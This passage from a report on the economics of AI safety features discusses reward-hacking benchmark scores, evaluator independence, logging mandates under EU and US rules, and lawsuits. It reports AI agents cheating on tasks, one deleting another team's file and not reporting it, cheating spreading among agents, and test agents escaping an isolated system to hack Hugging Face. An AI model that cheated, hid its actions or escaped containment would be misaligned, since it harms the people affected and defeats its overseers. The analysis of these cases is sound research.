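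The agencies are also identical, and the values of 0.5 are illustrative; nobody has estimated them from real contracts. More important for pricing, the provider cannot sell a safety feature separately, because all its safety work goes into one model and the customer pays one fee. The results therefore apply better to model training than to audit logs, for which Mussa and Rosen's model of a monopolist is a better guide.

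### Can buyers see how safe a model is?

Tsoy's provider earns more from a safer model because the agencies know how safe it is when they bargain. If they couldn't tell, they would pay the same fee however much the provider had spent on safety, so the provider would have no reason to spend anything on it. This is the problem Akerlof described for used cars. Independent tests could reduce it by letting customers compare the safety of models before they buy.

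Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of its own tests on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example. An agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models in this way, including these:

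| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller gaps may be. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

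A customer could not have guessed these results from the maker's name. Google's two models in the table are almost 55 percentage points apart, and Anthropic's Opus improved by ten points from one version to the next. Price is not a reliable guide either. GPT-6.2 Sol costs less than Astra and cheats about as rarely, so OpenAI customers who choose the cheaper model do not seem to get much worse behaviour on this test.

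Providers can also improve a bad score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a company's training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect how much its models cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If cheating depended only on a model's capability, publishing the scores would give companies little reason to spend more on reducing cheating.

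### What the scores miss

AISI's tests show how much a score depends on the task. Its researchers gave models cybersecurity challenges and counted any attempt to break the rules as cheating. In 475 runs each, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 12.6% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most of the models at the top of Gray Swan's list are newer than these, so the two sets of results don't conflict, but a customer who wants an agent for security work would learn more from AISI's. The real rates may be higher, because AISI used an automated monitor to detect cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that the monitor may have missed some.

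A model's rank also depends on the kind of safety being tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection. A firm whose agents open emails from strangers might reasonably care more about prompt injection than about cheating.

Companies can also get good results by training a model to do well on tests. Cotra argues that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to game the benchmarks they report. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers cannot train on them directly. They could still train on similar tasks, and would have more reason to if customers began choosing models by their scores.

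*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of earlier attempts, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company that runs hundreds of agents together could therefore see much more cheating than tests of individual agents suggest.

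Customers also have to trust the tester. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Anderson worried about a similar conflict at security laboratories that depended on vendors for their fees. Gray Swan's promise to publish every result makes it harder to hide a client's bad score. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the independence of outside evaluators in general, and about the science of testing.

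### Do buyers act on what they learn?

The tracker had been public for four days by 5 December, so it is too early to tell whether its scores have affected sales. Customers already had some information from other users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, and its automated classifier rated 121 of them as severe. Customers could use the reports to learn what can go wrong, but not to choose a model, because nobody has verified them and they don't show how often agents work without trouble.

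A score is also hard to turn into a price. Suppose a firm gives agents 1,000 tasks a month and loses $2 each time one cheats. If its tasks were like Gray Swan's scenarios, cheating would cost it $1,256 a month with the worst model in the table and $16 with the best, a difference of $1,240. If only one task in a hundred offered a similar chance to cheat, the difference would be $12.40, and a slightly higher price per token could easily cancel that saving. To know which figure is closer, the firm would have to know how often its own tasks offer such a chance.

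Businesses acted on Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which they could read and compare with their own obligations. A model's cheating rate is harder to act on because customers have to estimate how it would affect their own work. Large buyers could do this by testing models on their own tasks before signing a contract, but small firms would probably have to rely on published scores.

Better information would do less for safeguards that mainly protect people other than the customer. Gray Swan also measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's protections against helping with chemical weapons, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. An accountancy practice could understand both figures and still have no reason of its own to pay more for the model with the lower one.

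## Legal duties that put safety features in the base product

A law can end a surcharge by making it illegal to sell the product without the feature. A law that instead requires customers to use the feature may let the seller charge them more for it. In the worked example, the provider can charge large customers only $60 for the plan with an audit log, because they could buy the basic plan instead. If a law required them to use a log, they would lose that alternative and the provider could charge them $65. If the law instead required a log in every plan, the provider would earn the most by selling everyone the product with a log for $24.

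HIPAA already requires American clinics to record activity in computer systems that hold patients' records. Clinics need Anthropic's Enterprise plan to use its chat product with those records. The duty to record activity falls on the clinic, and the law leaves Anthropic free to set the price.

### Rear-view cameras and a cockpit warning

American buyers of many cars once had to choose an expensive model or an options package to get a rear-view camera. Many of the people killed by reversing cars were small children, who had no say in which options the driver bought. In 2008 Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the road safety regulator, to decide what drivers must be able to see behind them. The regulator missed its 2011 deadline, issued the rule in 2014 and gave manufacturers until May 2018 to fit cameras to all new cars.

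The regulator estimated the cost at up to about $140 a car, or about $45 if the car already had a suitable screen. For a $20,000 car, $140 is 0.7% of the price. The regulator expected nearly three-quarters of new cars to have cameras by 2018 without the rule, so the rule mostly affected the rest, which probably included many of the cheapest models.

A safety feature on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner depended on an optional extra by mistake. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle at which it meets the air, and Boeing meant every MAX to warn the pilots if the two readings differed. But the software activated the warning only on aircraft with an optional display of the angle, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing found the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and left the correction for a later software update. Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019,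 killing 346 people, and the warning did not work on either.

Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the first crash, though a working one might not have prevented the crashes. The sensor had also been faulty on the previous flight. No warning appeared, so that crew could not report one to the mechanics, who could have used it much like an audit log.

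After regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator required every aircraft to have a working warning before flying again. Regulators could do this because an airliner needs official approval to carry passengers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't need approval for the features in a chat plan.

### The EU's rules on logs

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the closest equivalent for logs to the American rule on cameras. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. The logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential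 services.

The EU AI Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it professionally. *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot new risks, let the provider monitor the system after selling it and let the deployer monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control.

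Six months is slightly longer than the 180 days covered by Anthropic's audit log exports and Microsoft's standard log. A deployer relying on either would have to save copies before the oldest records became unavailable.

The Act sets few requirements for what an ordinary log must contain. Only logs for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, must record the start and end of each use and the names of the people overseeing the system. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, nevertheless lists those details as minimum contents. Under the Act, the provider of a system that ranks job applicants has more freedom to decide which events matter.

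None of these articles forbids charging for logs. A provider can raise the price of a high-risk system to cover them, but it cannot sell a cheaper version that is unable to keep logs, because every version must meet Article 12. Articles 19 and 26(6) do not settle who pays if a deployer wants copies of logs that the provider holds, so a provider might charge for a convenient export. Other EU laws do ban particular charges. From January 2027, for example, the Data Act prohibits cloud companies from charging customers for switching to a rival.

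The rules do less for customers on chat plans. Claude does not become high-risk just because someone could use it for a high-risk task, so a European accountancy practice that uses Claude Team for bookkeeping gains no right to a log. If the practice set Claude up to rank job applicants, Article 25 could make the practice the provider of a high-risk system, because it would have changed the purpose of a general-purpose one. The practice would then have to provide the logging that its plan lacks.

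The practice could ask Anthropic for information and reasonable technical access, but Article 25 releases the original provider from the duty to supply them if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The practice might then have to build its own record-keeping, buy a specialist hiring product or stop using Claude for the task. For such a firm, the Act would work more like HIPAA than like the camera rule.

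The logging rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so a provider could sell a hiring tool without logs in November 2027 and keep selling the same design. The exemption may not last long for AI companies, which change their products often, although a new model might not always count as a significant design change.

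### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices to provide security updates free of charge, normally for at least five years. The only exception is for tailor-made products, where the maker and a business customer may agree on different terms. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

The Act also requires products to come with secure default settings and, where applicable, to install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. It does not require the discount that August and colleagues proposed for customers who accept automatic updates.

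A product must also record and monitor internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, if the maker's own risk assessment shows that this is relevant, and the user must be able to opt out. As with the AI Act, the maker may charge for the product but cannot sell a cheaper version that fails the requirement. A maker could use the risk assessment to argue that an app for two-person offices needs only a basic record. The logging requirement also doesn't clearly include a log that an employer can search across all its staff, a feature Anthropic and OpenAI leave out of their small-business plans.

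It is uncertain how far the Act covers chat services. It applies to apps that people install and to any remote processing by the maker that the apps need to work. The ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps seem to qualify, and they do little without the models on their makers' servers. A service used only through a web browser generally falls outside the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably find it simpler to build one log for both the desktop and browser versions, but the Act would not require them to include the browser version.

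### Governments as customers

A government can also set conditions for what its own agencies buy. In August 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies, issued memorandum M-21-31. It specified what agencies' computer systems must log and set a timetable for meeting progressively higher standards. For most types of log, agencies had to keep records ready for use for 12 months and in storage for another 18 months.

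The memorandum imposed duties on the agencies but not on their suppliers. An agency whose Microsoft licence lacked a required log could comply by paying for a better licence, so the rule by itself helped Microsoft charge more. It put downward pressure on the price only because CISA, OMB and the White House's cyber office negotiated with Microsoft for all the agencies.

OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), memorandum M-26-14, withdrew M-21-31 on 22 May 2026. It requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. An agency must be able to tell from them who did something, which data that person opened, changed or destroyed, and whether anyone's access rights changed. These duties also cover systems that outside companies run for an agency. If that includes an agency's AI assistant, the agency would struggle to comply with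 a plan like ChatGPT Business, which has no such log.

M-26-14 does not cover what suppliers may charge. Its retention period could even support a surcharge, because Microsoft's standard log keeps records for only six months. An agency on the standard licence must store older records elsewhere or buy the premium version.

In January, OMB withdrew another purchasing rule, which had required agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed secure development practices. OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies can still ask for such assurances, but each must now decide for itself, which leaves them with less bargaining power than CISA had with Microsoft.

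A purchasing rule could go further and require agencies to buy only AI services that include logs in every plan. If the rule didn't cover every plan, small firms might gain nothing, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have government versions of their products, and either could add free logs to those while leaving its small-business plan unchanged. Microsoft's concession helped private companies because Microsoft extended it to its standard customers as well.

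### California's lawsuit and the FTC's inquiry

If liability made providers pay for enough of the harm that missing logs cause, they would include logs in the base product, as they did in the worked example. The most prominent American cases of autumn 2026 concern failures other than missing logs.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by AI agents that the company was testing. The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated system and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments, missed signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised such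 tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta argues that this conduct is a public nuisance and breaks California's law against unfair business practices. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

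If California wins, OpenAI will probably have to pay for better containment and monitoring of its own experiments. These are provider safeguards, so OpenAI could recover the cost only through its general prices. California argues in its complaint that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. A court that accepted this would make OpenAI pay for an externality, as Varian proposed for network operators. But the argument concerns people endangered by OpenAI's tests, so it would not help an accountancy practice whose bookkeeper leaked a file.

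At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's treatment of its users, including dangerous medical advice and harm to children. These cases bear more directly on the base product because many of the users pay nothing. But they mostly concern how the model behaves, so a state that won would be more likely to obtain safer answers and protections for children than audit logs for employers.

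The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened its own investigation in summer 2026. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, which an FTC spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

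The FTC could in principle examine surcharges, because its power over unfair and deceptive practices can extend to how companies charge for services (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). But the agency has not indicated that it is looking at the price of logs. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. That warning, too, concerns safeguards that every customer shares.

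A case about surcharges would also be hard to win. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A provider would answer that the accountants saw on the feature list that Team had no audit log, and that they could have bought Enterprise. The FTC could reply that the accountants' clients had no such choice. The FTC would have a simpler case for deception if a provider had advertised records that the plan did not keep.

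Private lawsuits may not fill the gap. Business software contracts usually cap what the customer can recover, often at about a year's fees, which would be $2,880 for the accountancy practice. Its clients have no contract with the AI provider, and without one, American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, makes software companies liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data, so it wouldn't cover a leak of a company's accounts.

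### What a mandate could cost

Opponents argue that mandates make the cheapest plan more expensive. In the worked example, small customers would pay $4 more for a log worth $4 to them, so they would be no worse off. With strong competition, the price would rise only by the cost of running the log.

The outcome is worse if small customers matter less to the provider. Deneckere and McAfee's work on damaged goods suggests that a provider required to include the log in every plan might then sell only to large customers. A regulator would need to know a lot about a provider's customers to rule this out.

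Requiring logs in every AI plan seems unlikely to raise prices much. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for small businesses, and both added single sign-on to their small-business plans while cutting the seat price. Storing a record of sign-ins and uploads also probably costs far less than running the model. Prices are more likely to rise for features that need continuous computing or human help, such as threat detection, because their cost alone could add noticeably to a $20 seat. A provider that could no longer use logs to steer some customers to a more expensive plan might also move another feature out of the cheap one.

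Some mandates are not worth their cost even when everyone can afford them. The road safety regulator estimated that rear-view cameras would cost more than the benefits it could value in dollars. It required them anyway, partly because so many victims were young children, often killed by a parent. Similarly, if every plan had to include a log, it would be wasted on the many offices that never looked at it. Whether the rule was worthwhile would depend on how much harm the other offices prevented by using the log, mostly harm to people who were neither buyers nor sellers.

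A mandate can also keep a poor standard in force. OMB took almost five years to replace M-21-31, for example, and concluded that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither practical nor cost-effective for most agencies. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had missed the memorandum's final deadline. OMB withdrew the memorandum before the detailed guidance for its successor was ready. One analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned how much harm that gap might do.

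The replacement, M-26-14, has its own inconsistency. It sets a minimum of six months of searchable logs, but its table of standards requires only three months for "Advanced", the highest level with a deadline. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still fall below the stated minimum.

A looser rule, such as Article 12, avoids some of this by describing what logs are for and leaving the details to providers and technical standards. But a provider that must include a log and cannot charge separately for it has little reason to make it good, and customers may not notice what it misses. Microsoft's standard licences already included an audit log before July 2023, so a law that only required one would have changed nothing. Lawmakers would have had to foresee the need for the specific record that revealed Storm-0558 and require it.
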